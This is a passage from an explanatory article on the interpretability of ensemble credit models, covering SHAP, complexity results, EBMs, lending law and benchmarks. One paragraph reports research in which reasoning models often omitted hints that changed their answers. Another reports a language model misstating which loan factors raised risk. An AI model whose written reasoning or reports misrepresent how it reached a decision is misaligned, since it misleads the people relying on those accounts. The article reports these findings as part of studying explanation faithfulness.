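The weighted sum of the increases is 11/24, or about 0.46. The same calculation gives 1/12, about 0.08, for each of the other two features. The three values add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's certain refusal and the average refusal rate.

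### How hard these explanations are to compute

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how the computing time for such explanations grows with the size of the model. Besides the three explanations above, they considered two more basic questions: whether a given set of features is sufficient and, if it isn't, for what share of the possible values of the other features the decision stays the same.

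Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If that power is two, doubling the size quadruples the time. For the harder problems below, known methods can take exponential time, so one extra feature may double the time.

These harder problems fall into several classes. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem but has no known quick way to find one. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, such as an applicant who shows that a supposedly sufficient set is not sufficient. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions, and a #P-hard problem is at least as difficult. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution is a coNP problem. The results rely on the assumption, shared by most computer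 scientists, that these classes are harder than polynomial time.

| Question about one decision | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
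| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| For what share of other values does the decision stay the same? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values? | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Combining decision trees makes all five questions harder to answer. This does not happen with neural networks, because a single network is already hard to explain and a program can quickly merge several networks into one larger one.

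Keeping every base model small does not solve the problem, as one of the paper's constructions shows. The construction starts with a rule of the form "refuse if A and B, or if C and D, or if...", with n clauses. It uses a tiny tree for each clause and adds n − 1 trees that always vote to refuse. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees is n, so the ensemble refuses exactly when at least one clause is true. Tiny trees can therefore represent any rule of this form, and determining whether such a rule refuses everybody is a standard coNP-complete problem.

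Even an ensemble of two linear models can be hard to explain. Suppose two models add up the same weights for an applicant's features. One votes to approve if the total is above 1,000, the other votes to approve if it is below 1,000, and one vote is enough for approval. The pair refuses only applicants whose total is exactly 1,000, so to find out whether it can refuse anyone, the lender has to check whether any of the weights add up to exactly 1,000. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues' proof for two models starts from it. (Their proof that finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete uses five linear models, and Shapley values are hard to compute even for the decisions of one.) However, subset-sum is only hard when the weights can be very large. The points on a scorecard are usually small, so a lender that combines two scorecards would probably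 not run into this difficulty.

Limiting the number of trees helps. Each applicant ends up in one leaf of every tree, so k trees with at most m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. If k is fixed, a program can go through them all in polynomial time and answer four of the five questions. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for one tree, but a program can still find a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

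Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who need explanations to use fewer, deeper trees. Two trees with 32 leaves each have at most 1,024 combinations, while sixteen trees with four leaves each have the same total number of leaves but can have over four billion. They don't test how following this advice affects accuracy. Boosted models often contain hundreds of trees, and even ten trees with 100 leaves each would have up to 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to list.

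These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every ensemble, but the ensembles that a lender trains on real loans may be much easier to explain. Other researchers translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and give them to SAT solvers, which often handle large formulas quickly even though their worst-case running time is exponential.

Computing time is also a poor measure of how well people can understand a model, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish the two. A computer can follow a path through a tree with 10,000 leaves instantly, but nobody could understand the whole tree. An explainable boosting machine is readable even though it contains many small trees, because each tree uses at most two features and their sum can be shown as a set of plots.

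### Adding scores instead of counting votes

The difficulty depends a lot on how the ensemble combines its models. If two linear models give an applicant the scores w₁·x + b₁ and w₂·x + b₂, the average is

((w₁ + w₂)/2)·x + (b₁ + b₂)/2

Averaging the raw scores of two linear models gives another linear model, which is as easy to explain as either of the originals. Hard voting first turns each score into a yes or no, so the lender can no longer merge the weights. Averaging probabilities also differs from averaging scores, because logistic regression converts its linear score into a probability along an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not another curve of that kind. Bassan and colleagues extend their results to ensembles that average probabilities, but the results cannot apply to an average of raw linear scores.

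*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common versions of Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for an ensemble of decision trees that adds up its trees' scores, but are hard to compute for one that takes a vote. Adding scores makes the computation easier because the Shapley values for a sum of functions are the sums of the values for each function, so a program can explain each tree separately and add the results.

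However, this explains the score, not the refusal. Suppose applicants are refused if their estimate is above 8%, and a missed payment adds 2 percentage points to the estimates of two applicants, one at 9% and one at 30%. Without the missed payment, only the applicant at 9% would have been accepted, but both explanations show the same 2-point contribution.

### What TreeSHAP computes

SHAP is the most common way of explaining predictions with Shapley values, and TreeSHAP is its fast version for trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP and gives its running time as proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 256 leaves each and a depth of 8, that is about 8 million steps, which take a computer well under a second. Applying the Shapley formula directly to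 50 features would mean going through about 10¹⁵ sets of features.

This speed depends on an assumption about the features outside S. Ideally, v(S) would average over realistic applicants who share the known features, but Marzouk and colleagues report that this is NP-hard even for a single tree when the applicants come from a dataset. TreeSHAP has two variants that avoid this problem.

When the path-dependent variant reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. The interventional variant fills in unknown features from a background sample of other applicants, so it can combine one person's loan amount with another person's income, even if no real applicant has that combination. It gets slower as the sample grows, and the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

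The path-dependent variant can give different explanations for trees that always make the same predictions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two such trees for which the most important feature differs on a sizeable share of inputs. The interventional variant doesn't have this flaw, because its values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. Still, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used in practice. The paper introduces an algorithm, since adopted by the boosted-tree program XGBoost, that computes this variant up to about ten times faster on an ordinary processor. The flaw remains because the algorithm produces the same values.

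Neither variant works for a stack of mixed models. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a small neural network to combine four boosted-tree models and another neural network on a public dataset of 32,581 loans. To explain the stack's predictions, they had to treat it as a black box and estimate Shapley values by running it repeatedly on altered inputs, which they did for 100 applicants. The stack had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.940 for a random forest. But at the thresholds they chose, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test set, a very small gain for losing TreeSHAP.

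### Whether the explanations can be trusted

Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features. If the first is yes, the model outputs 1 whatever the second is. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. For an input with two yeses, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1 and the second makes no difference, yet the first has a SHAP value of 0 and the second has a value of 0.25.

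The first feature correctly gets a SHAP value of zero because two effects cancel. With nothing else known, learning the first feature raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. If the second feature is already known, learning the first lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. SHAP measures how features move the output away from its average, but it does not identify which features guarantee that output. The example is artificial, but it shows that a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still be relevant.

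In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, methods like SHAP can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, such as whether changing a feature would help an applicant. They point out that running the model repeatedly can work better once the question is clear. If an applicant asks whether smaller debts would have led to approval, the lender can enter smaller debts and see whether the ensemble approves the application.

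Reasonable explanation methods also disagree. LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, fits a simple linear model to the ensemble's outputs for inputs similar to the applicant's. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. On another credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. If a lender reports only the top few reasons, the choice of method could decide which ones an applicant sees.

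Explanations also depend on which model the lender chooses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same kind, such as two tree-based models, mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, so this disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. But a SHAP ranking describes a particular model and may reveal little about the applicant's finances.

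### When averaging makes explanations steadier

Ensembles can also help with explanations. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied boosted trees with overlapping features, such as a tumour's radius and perimeter. Which of the two the first tree uses is almost a matter of chance. Later trees tend to use the same feature because each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A different random seed can reverse the features' importance ranking with hardly any effect on the predictions.

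One remedy for SHAP values that vary between training runs is to train many boosted models independently and average their SHAP values. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised the agreement between repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement. Retraining with different seeds and averaging achieved about 0.86. On simulated data, a single boosted model with about as many trees as the whole collection was the least reproducible option, so the improvement came from the models' independence rather than their total size.

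Because Shapley values are additive across models, the average of the models' SHAP values explains their average score, as long as they all use the same background data. A lender that deploys the average therefore gets a steadier explanation of the score it uses. If it deploys only one of the models, the averaged explanation describes the ensemble, which did not make the decision.

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, found a similar benefit for attention, the weights with which some neural networks combine parts of their input. People often read these weights as a sign of which parts mattered. To test this, the team had networks classify whether collections of 250 items, such as pictures of digits, contained certain kinds of item. The team knew which items mattered, so they could use an AUC to measure how well the attention weights picked them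 out. They counted an explanation as bad if its AUC was 0.65 or lower.

Some networks classified the collections perfectly but had bad attention weights, so accuracy did not reliably show whether the weights were bad. The team then averaged the weights of 20 networks, either copies of one design or a mix of designs. The table gives the percentage of bad explanations for four of the nine tasks. The "either" and "both" tasks had two important kinds of item, and the network had to detect whether exactly one or both, respectively, were present.

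| Task | One network | 20 copies of one design | 20 networks of mixed designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers, one kind | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Simulated numbers, both | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Simulated numbers, either | 42.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pictures of digits, both | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Mixing model designs in an ensemble removed the bad explanations entirely in seven of the nine tasks. Using copies of one design was riskier, because most copies of some designs had the same fault. The tasks were synthetic, so the percentages may differ in real applications.

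### Language models that vote

A lender might use a language model to judge whether a payslip supports the income an applicant has stated. A common way to make the answers more accurate is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and take the most frequent answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that taking the most common of 64 answers raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 71.0%, the average for a single try, to 86.7%.

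The majority vote has the same weakness as the three trees. Suppose that, out of 20 answers, eight accept the payslip, seven reject it because the employer's name is wrong, and five reject it because the pay is too low. Rejection wins by 12 votes to eight, but neither reason for rejection appears in a majority of the 20 answers. If the lender shows the applicant one of the seven answers that cite the employer's name, the applicant does not learn that the other 13 do not cite it as a problem.

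The lender could instead have the model vote on each fact and apply a fixed rule to the results. The vote would be 13 to 7 that the name is right and 15 to 5 that the pay is high enough, so the payslip would pass. Voting on facts gives a traceable reason, but it can also reverse the decision, as it does here. The lender needs to test which procedure is more accurate.

Even a single written line of reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

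A language model asked to write up the reasons for a decision afterwards can get them wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a model the SHAP and LIME results for an applicant who wanted to borrow as much as they earned in a year. The size of the loan was by far the biggest factor, but the model's fluent explanation left it out. The model also wrote that the applicant's age, income and purpose for the loan raised the risk, when the results showed that all three lowered it. This was one case with a model of only 2.7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng recommend that software compare every generated explanation with the underlying figures and replace it with a standard template if they don't match.

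### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or tell them they have a right to ask for those reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The rule's official commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For a linear scorecard, this gives the same ranking as SHAP because, as Thackshanaramana notes, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average.

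An ensemble makes it harder to be confident that the reasons given for a decision are the real ones. In Pratama and Tseng's stacked ensemble, SHAP ranked previous defaults 16th of 17 features, because the model relied on a loan grade that already took them into account. A notice based on this ranking would probably mention the grade and omit the defaults behind it, which would describe the model accurately but be of little use to the applicant.

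The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit even when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects, so lenders should check whether a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B impose the duty to give specific reasons, so it remains even if the guidance is withdrawn.

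Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them. These include systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that public bodies use to decide who can receive benefits. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method.

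Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it is less clear whether people can already use the right it grants. A lender or public body would be safer preparing for requests now.

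EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this with any ensemble by changing the applicant's data and running the model once more, although it may be hard to find the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

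## Finding out whether an interpretable model would do as well

Explanations of an ensemble can be slow to compute, unstable or misleading. The lender could avoid these problems by using a model that people can read directly, but researchers disagree about how much less accurate such a model would be.

### The case that accuracy need not suffer

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading critic of using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Black boxes are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

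Their case is strongest for tables in which each feature means something by itself, such as income or the number of missed payments. On such data most methods reach similar accuracy, and even logistic regression is often hard to beat. They add that benchmarks miss part of the value of a readable model because the data is fixed in advance. In a real project, people who can follow the model notice and correct mistakes in the data, which raises accuracy.

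One example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It can require over 130 inputs, and typing errors in these have affected decisions. Yet it seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables.

Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat. They claim only that some interpretable model will do as well as the black box, not that a five-line scorecard will.

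One reason to expect such a model is that a dataset often has many different models that are almost equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose training error L is within a margin θ of the best model's:

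Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender considers every scorecard that gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for each of ten features. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, of these. Suppose also that the best one is wrong on 7.0% of past loans and that 2,000 of them are wrong on 7.5% or less. For a margin of half a percentage point, the Rashomon set then has 2,000 members and the ratio is about 0.2%.

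A large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, meaning some model and everything within δ of it. That ball must include a simple model, which is almost as accurate as the best model because it belongs to the Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) illustrates a set with room for four separate balls, which must contain at least four simple models.

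It is usually impossible to count the models in a Rashomon set, but Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple check. If several standard methods do about equally well on the same data without overfitting, the set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. They also studied what happens as a model class grows, for instance when trees get deeper. At first the error falls while the Rashomon ratio holds steady or rises, then the error barely changes while the ratio falls. They saw this pattern on all 52 datasets they tried, and the turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

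*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise in the outcomes makes large Rashomon sets more common. Noisy data are easy to overfit, so analysts who check their models on held-out data tend to choose simpler model classes, in which a larger share of models is close to the best. The paper lists lending among the fields where that share is often large. This makes sense, because many defaults follow an illness or job loss that a lender could not have predicted from the application.

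The argument's supporters acknowledge its limits. The effect may be weaker on problems without noise, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct cases with an extremely small Rashomon set.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

Requiring a model to be interpretable rules out some of the models that the lender could otherwise have used. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out the consequences without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort models into interpretable and not interpretable, and that this judgement does not depend on the training data. The error of a trained model then has two parts:

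error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from the lender picking a model using a limited number of loans. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce the approximation error, since the larger class already contains the best interpretable model. But it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

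Whether accuracy falls depends on which change is bigger, and that depends on the amount of data. In standard theory, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. With invented error rates, the comparison might look like this:

| Training loans | Flexible model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0% | 5.3 + 0.4 = 5.7% |
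| 40,000 | 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5% | 5.3 + 0.2 = 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 + 0.1 = 5.1% | 5.3 + 0.04 = 5.34% |

With few loans, the interpretable model is more accurate. With a million, hardly any estimation error remains in either class, and the flexible model's error is lower by almost the full difference in approximation error. If the interpretable class also had an approximation error of 5.0%, the interpretable model would never become less accurate than the flexible one.

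When the flexible class can predict almost perfectly, its estimation error may shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is much faster than otherwise. This can cancel the advantage that the interpretable class has on small datasets. So an accuracy gap is most likely where there is little noise, according to both this theory and the work on Rashomon sets.

Requiring an interpretable model can also increase the computing time needed for learning. Suppose the lender wants a rule of the form "refuse if A, or if B, or if C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all be true. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no polynomial-time method can reliably learn such a rule. But any such rule is equivalent to one long list of conditions that must all be true, each of the form "u or v or w", and a program can learn that list in polynomial time. With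 30 yes/no features, it has to consider 60³ = 216,000 possible conditions. The result can be just as accurate as the short rule, but it may be far too long to read.

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. This is compatible with Rudin's position, which is about what happens on real data.

### An ensemble that people can read

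The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one of the most accurate interpretable models for tables. It is a generalized additive model, which means that it adds up a separate effect for each feature. In an EBM, a limited number of feature pairs also have effects:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that can take any shape, so the model can learn that risk rises steeply once debts pass 40% of income and then levels off. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), an early large comparison of ways to train additive models, explains that this flexibility makes them more accurate than linear models. They remain easy to interpret as long as the features don't interact.

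An EBM learns its curves by boosting, in these steps:

1. The program starts from a constant score that matches the average default rate.
2. It trains a very small tree that uses only the first feature to correct the current errors, and adds a small fraction of that correction to the score.
3. It does the same with the next feature, and after the last one it starts again. It continues for up to thousands of rounds, until the error on held-out data stops improving.
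4. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Since they depend on only one feature, their sum is a single curve, which the program stores as a table.
5. It looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining error and trains small trees on those pairs. The effect of each pair is a grid, which the lender can plot as a heat map.

The program normally repeats this on several samples of the data and averages the resulting curves. The differences between samples also provide error bars.

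To score an applicant, the program looks up one number in each table and adds them. For an invented applicant, the main terms might be:

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Constant | −3.2 |
| Debts are 45% of income | +0.6 |
| Missed payment in the past year | +0.5 |
| Eight months in current job | +0.2 |
| Bank balance | −0.3 |
| Debts and time in job together | +0.1 |
| Total | −2.1 |

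The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so the estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^2.1), or 10.9%, and the lender refuses the application. If the curve for missed payments is −0.1 at zero, the same applicant with no missed payments would have a score of −2.7 and a risk of 6.3%, which is low enough for approval. These figures come directly from the model's calculation, so the lender doesn't need a separate method to estimate them.

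Some questions that are very hard to answer for a vote among trees are simple for a model that adds up one-feature effects. To check whether certain features guarantee a refusal, the lender gives every other feature the value that lowers the score most and sees whether the total is still too high. Pair effects complicate this check, because the value of one feature that lowers the score most may depend on another feature.

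An EBM is an ensemble, so combining models doesn't necessarily make a predictor unreadable. Ordinary boosted trees are hard to read because their trees can combine features without restriction. Thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and over 140,000 groups of five, and an effect that depends on five features can't be plotted.

The depth of the trees limits these interactions. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single feature, so adding up the scores of many such trees gives only one-feature effects. At depth 2, each path through a tree involves at most two features, so the ensemble has no effects beyond pairs. The lender could make its existing boosted trees much more readable by changing this one setting. However, boosted trees of depth 2 may still use hundreds of pairs, whereas an EBM keeps only the most useful ones.

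### What the benchmarks found

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compare interpretable models on many datasets. The TabArena benchmark also includes EBMs.

| Study | Models compared | Datasets | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruschel and colleagues | 7 additive models and 7 other common models | 20 | 68,500 runs |
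| Billa and colleagues | 16 interpretable methods | 137 regression, 79 classification | over 700,000 training runs |
| Erickson and colleagues (TabArena) | 16 kinds of model, including EBMs | 51 | about 25 million models |

Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, compared five additive models with six traditional ones and came to the same conclusion.

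Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other. On regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, EBMs came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models and single decision trees did worse. The same methods still did best when the researchers removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter.

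On classification tasks, such as predicting who will default, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple method, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. The team also tried to use a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and class balance, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification. A lender therefore can't tell from a description of its data which interpretable model to choose, and will have to try several.

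TabArena gives the most direct comparison between EBMs and black boxes. Times in the table are medians in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Training time, tuned | Prediction time, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 417 | 0.33 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1,332 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 373 | 0.09 |
| Linear model | 856 | 882 | 47 | 0.07 |

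The tuned EBM is 214 Elo points below tuned LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about 23% of datasets, from 1/(1 + 10^(214/400)). But it predicts about 16 times faster than LightGBM, and it should beat the tuned linear model on about 88% of datasets.

The size of the gap varies a lot between datasets, as these results for tuned models show:

| Dataset | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | Linear model |
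|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-g | AUC | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.780 |
| credit_card_clients_default | AUC | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.745 |
| churn (customers who leave) | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.816 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| Strength of concrete | Error | 4.43 | 4.24 | 8.16 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 1.96 | 1.48 | 4.75 |

The EBM is behind by 0.010 and 0.002 on the two credit datasets, and even the larger gap is within the spread across test folds. Its error is 32% higher than LightGBM's on wing noise, which follows physical laws, and 17% higher on diamond prices.

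This pattern broadly fits the theory that noise in the data narrows the gap. Nobody can predict defaults very well from an application form, so a more flexible model can't do much better. But noise may not be the whole explanation, since the sound a wing makes could also depend on three or more features acting together, which an EBM can't represent.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from imprecisely stated conclusions. If the trade-off were strict, black boxes would always be more accurate, but an EBM beats LightGBM on 23% of datasets. LightGBM is still the better choice for accuracy on a new dataset. Billa and colleagues' study can't settle the question because it included no black boxes.

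With default settings, EBMs and LightGBM have almost the same rating in TabArena, but trying 200 alternative settings raised LightGBM by 244 points and EBMs by only 34. A study that tunes its models heavily could therefore find a large gap where one with little tuning could find none. TabArena's rules did not put EBMs at a disadvantage. Their training sometimes ran past the one-hour limit that applied to other models, which helped them slightly.

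The choice of settings to tune can even reverse a ranking. The researchers who introduced IGANN, an additive model based on neural networks, found that it could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often did better. They say the results differ because the IGANN researchers had switched off the EBM's pair effects.

The insurance-pricing blog Burning Cost (2026) describes a review of 143 papers in which the research team doing the work explained 76–97% of the variation in how model families compared. None of the datasets came from insurance and the neural networks were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to credit, but they are still a good reason to have the same people tune both models.

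The choice of measure also matters. Elo ignores the size of a win, so TabArena's error figures are more informative. The best method on each dataset had an error on average 15% lower than the tuned EBM's and 9% lower than tuned LightGBM's. For classification, Billa and colleagues mainly used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on a cut-off, but the ranking was no clearer when they used the Brier score.

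A lender that wants to know all the accuracy it gives up for interpretability should also compare its EBM with a tabular foundation model, since these now tend to beat boosted trees. In Kalelioğlu's test, which did not include EBMs, even logistic regression had a slightly higher rating (554) than XGBoost (527).

### The limits of additive models

Correlated features can make an additive model's curves misleading. Suppose applicants' incomes and bank balances almost always rise and fall together. One model might subtract 0.4 from a well-off applicant's risk score for high income and nothing for a high balance. Another might subtract 0.8 for the income and add 0.4 for the balance. The two make nearly the same predictions, but in the second, a higher balance raises the predicted risk. Here the Rashomon effect is a problem, because equally accurate models can lead to different explanations of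 the same applicant's score.

An EBM learns in small steps, cycling through the features, so it tends to split an effect among correlated features rather than assign it all to one. An important effect split among five similar features can then look like five minor ones. The lender can drop or merge such features before training. It can also require a curve to move in only one direction so that, for example, more missed payments never lower the estimated risk.

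An additive model can also have too many curves to read. A loan officer might learn to use 15 graphs but not 200 graphs and 50 heat maps. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas propose addressing this during tuning, by searching for models that predict well while using few features, few interactions and few curves that change direction. The search produces a set of models with different compromises between these aims, so the lender can see how much each simplification reduces accuracy.

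Several newer interpretable models might suit the lender better than an EBM, and some of them were in the 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues:

- IGANN had the longest training times of the methods they timed and did not do better than EBMs overall.
- GOSDT searches for the best small decision tree instead of choosing one question at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train.
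- PySR, a program for symbolic regression, was not significantly worse than EBMs at predicting numbers. It did relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because it favours very short formulas. The study did not use it for classification.

Another recent design is a neural additive model that uses a small neural network for each feature and lets users set their own constraints. *Exploring the balance between interpretability and performance* compares it with 12 other models on 56 datasets and reports that it was on average on the Pareto frontier. That result depends on how the model's developers chose to measure interpretability.

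### A comparison on the lender's own loans

The published results suggest that the lender would lose little accuracy by using an EBM, but it would need to run its own comparison to find out how much. That would take a few weeks. The figures below are illustrative.

The lender is considering the combination of boosted trees and a neural network that had an AUC of 0.796. It asks one team to tune this pair and an EBM on the same features and the same past loans, trying 200 settings for each kind of model. The team chooses the settings on validation data and then tests both options on 100,000 more recent loans, of which 4,000 defaulted. The EBM has an AUC of 0.787.

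A difference of 0.009 in AUC is hard to value, so the team converts it into defaults. It has each option refuse the riskiest 10% of the loans. This keeps the number of approvals equal, so that neither option looks better just because it is stricter. The two options make the same decision on 94,000 loans and disagree on the other 6,000:

| | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Only the EBM approves | 3,000 | 300 |
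| Only the pair approves | 3,000 | 240 |

The EBM would therefore let through 60 more defaults. The standard error of this difference is about √(300 + 240), or 23, so the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 106. If each default that replaces a repaid loan costs $4,000, the pair saves about $240,000 per 100,000 applications, with an interval from roughly $60,000 to $420,000.

This interval accounts only for chance in which loans were in the test set. The team should also retrain both options with different random seeds to see how much the result depends on chance in training. It should repeat the test on loans from several periods, because the gap may change with the economy. No test of this kind can cover applicants the lender refused.

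The lender has to weigh the savings against the pair's extra costs. Suppose it handles 100,000 applications a year and would spend $150,000 a year more on running, monitoring and explaining the pair than on the EBM. The pair is worth the extra cost only if it prevents at least 38 more defaults a year than the EBM would. The best estimate is 60, but the interval includes values below 38.

Before deciding, the team examines the loans on which the options disagree. Many of the applicants who defaulted after only the EBM approved them had high debts, had recently started a job and had applied to several other lenders that month. Applicants with only two of these traits were not especially risky. The EBM has no terms that combine three features, so it missed the added risk of having all three.

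The team adds a yes/no feature for this combination and retrains both options. Reusing the same test loans would make the EBM look better than it is, because the team found the pattern in them, so it tests both options on 100,000 loans from the following period. They disagree on 5,000. Of the 2,500 that only the EBM approves, 250 default, compared with 225 of the 2,500 that only the pair approves. The gap is now 25 defaults, with an interval from about −18 to 68.

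The interval includes both zero and 68 defaults, which would cost $272,000, so it does not show that the two are equally accurate. The lender should compare the best estimate with the 38 defaults the pair must prevent each year to cover its cost. The best estimate is 25, which means the pair would save about $100,000 a year and cost $150,000, so the lender chooses the EBM. If the gap had stayed at 60, the pair would have been about $90,000 a year cheaper overall, and the lender would have had to decide whether being able to read its own model was worth that much.

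## Getting the gain of an ensemble at lower cost

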